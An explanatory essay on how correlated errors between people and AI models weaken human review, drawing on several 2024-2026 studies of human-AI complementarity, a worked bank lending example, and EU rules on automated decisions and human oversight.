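Human review can catch fewer errors when a model's mistakes resemble people's. For example, a bank might choose between two models that are each wrong 10% of the time. One model's mistakes are unrelated to people's, and the other's are correlated with them (*r* = 0.5). The models are equally good when used alone, but more than five times as many errors get past a human reviewer with the humanlike model. Arthur's study of everyday explanations found a similar pattern, in which people did much worse on the items that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong.

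The calculation assumes that the reviewer judges each case before seeing the model's answer. A reviewer who reads the model's reasoning first may adopt its mistakes, which raises *r* even if the two would have made mistakes on different cases working separately.

It also assumes that someone settles every disagreement correctly, which is optimistic. With *r* = 0, the model and the reviewer disagree on 18% of cases, and each is wrong in half of them. If the bank settled these by coin toss, its error rate would be 10% again, and it would still have paid for the reviews. It would need to settle about 78% of disagreements correctly to recover that cost.

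The formula can be too pessimistic when a decision has many possible answers. It fits yes-or-no decisions, where the model and the reviewer always give the same answer if both are wrong. With more options, they can be wrong in different ways, and their disagreement still shows that something needs checking.

### How closely errors match in practice

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured this correlation on tasks that matter for supervising AI, such as spotting lies and unsafe plans. They collected answers from 416 people to 3,957 questions and took the most common answer among three people as the human answer. The human answer was right 62.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet's was right 65.3% of the time.

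The correlation between people's errors and models' errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's. At a correlation of 0.41, the bank's reviewer would catch about 53% of the model's errors, for a total cost of 97, which is barely better than no review. A second model with a correlation of 0.60 would catch 36%, but might still be worth using because it costs much less than a person. These correlations may not hold elsewhere, since Shi and colleagues picked tasks that models often get wrong.

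Other people in the study had help from a model. In one condition, they saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale. Their overall accuracy was almost unchanged, at 61.7%, but their accuracy on questions that Sonnet got wrong when working alone fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. In another condition, Gemini split the question into smaller ones and suggested answers to those it was confident about. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

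Calculated from the published percentages, the correlation between human and model errors is about 0.4 without help and between 0.6 and 0.7 with it. By that measure, the people who had help were about as similar to the model as another model would be. Shi and colleagues recruited the groups separately and can't show that they assigned people at random, so part of the difference may come from who took part. But the difference is large and occurred with both kinds of help.

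Showing people alternatives didn't protect them from the model's mistakes either. On the questions about lying, Sonnet sometimes preferred a wrong answer when the right one was also on the list. In those cases, people who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time, even though they weren't shown which answer Sonnet preferred.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compares numerical forecasts by people and by GPT-5 models. The correlation between their errors was 0.22 for the results of social science experiments and 0.96 for questions from ForecastBench. The second figure needs caution because the average squared errors on those questions were 0.51 for people and 0.45 for the model, far worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, so something was unusual about the forecasts or how they were scored. Forecast errors also overlap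 for a reason that doesn't depend on similar thinking, which is that a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction.

Their mathematical result doesn't depend on those data. If people know exactly how a model's forecasts relate to the truth, they can benefit from any new information in them. If they are unsure how good the model is, a positive correlation makes it much harder to use its forecasts in a way that is certain to help. The model then has to be good enough, and the person's own forecasts poor enough, to make up for the correlation. Byun and Wilder describe this as a move towards automation, since the person gains mainly by deferring to the model. They also tried prompts that told the model to think differently from people, but only one made the correlation negative, and only for the social science experiments.

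### Whether people and models do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. According to MIT Sloan, combinations were most promising when people outperformed the AI on their own and when the task was to create content. People who are better at a task are probably also better at telling when the AI is wrong, which could explain the first result. The experiments came out between January 2020 and June 2023, before reasoning models existed.

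Newer work has mostly found the same difficulty. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, combined people's answers with GPT-5-mini's, using confidence to decide whose answer to accept. The model alone was right 68.9% of the time, and the combination was right 69.3% of the time. People were right on 8.9% of questions where the model was wrong, so a larger gain was possible, but the model's confidence predicted its errors poorly.

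Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to the questions it was least confident about. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from questions the model had answered correctly, so people were mainly learning to agree with it.

The possible gain was larger in Shi and colleagues' study. Someone who always knew whether to believe the people or Sonnet would have been right 78.0% of the time, nearly 13 points better than Sonnet alone. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and source of answers. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Assuming that someone settles every disagreement correctly therefore leaves out most of the practical problem, which is working out which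 source to believe.

A result from medicine is more encouraging. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, because doctors and models made different mistakes. Having hundreds of possible conditions to choose from may have helped, because when a doctor and a model independently name the same one, it is likely to be right. A yes-or-no question offers no such clue when two judges disagree.

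If an organisation wants a person and a model to check each other, it should collect their answers separately and then compare them. It should also measure how often the final decision is better than the model's own, because using both may cost more without being more accurate.

### Before handing over a decision

A bank considering leaving loan decisions to a model should start by measuring the model's accuracy on loan files like its own. If the model makes no mistakes on *n* randomly chosen files, the bank can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. A hundred correct decisions are therefore compatible with an error rate of nearly 3%, and it takes about 300 without a mistake to rule out a rate above 1%. Each decision has to be on a different file, not a repeated run of the same few. Accuracy is also hard to measure because lenders never find out whether the people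 they refused would have repaid.

The bank can test consistency separately by running the same file several times, then changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the applicant's name or the order of the documents. If the decision changes, the file is a good candidate for human judgement. A decision that stays the same may still be wrong, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

The bank should then ask what its staff know that the model doesn't. For example, a loan officer may have heard that the applicant's employer is about to close. In the hiring experiment, people who read the model's reasoning made less use of a fact that the model didn't have. It is therefore safer for the officer to write down such facts and a provisional decision before reading the model's answer.

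How much review is worth paying for depends on whether mistakes can be undone. Based on the earlier figures, a review by an independent reviewer that costs 50 is worthwhile only if an error costs more than about 556. If the bank can correct a mistake cheaply when a customer complains, it may do better to skip routine review and make complaining easy. But an agent that is about to send a large payment or delete records should have to stop for approval, because a complaint would come too late.

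Someone also has to answer for the errors. That person needs the authority to overrule the model and enough time to look at the files, or the bank will have someone to blame but no real supervision.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company can make such decisions if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A company can't avoid the rule by having an employee approve every decision without reviewing it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender relies heavily on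 the score.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness or job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. The requirements for these uses were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so a lender needs to check which date now applies.

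The people in the hiring experiment relied too much on the model even though they knew what it lacked, so awareness may not be enough to prevent overreliance. A lender that wants its reviewers to catch errors could have them judge a sample of files without seeing the model's answers, then compare their decisions with the model's. That would also let the lender estimate *r* for its own staff.
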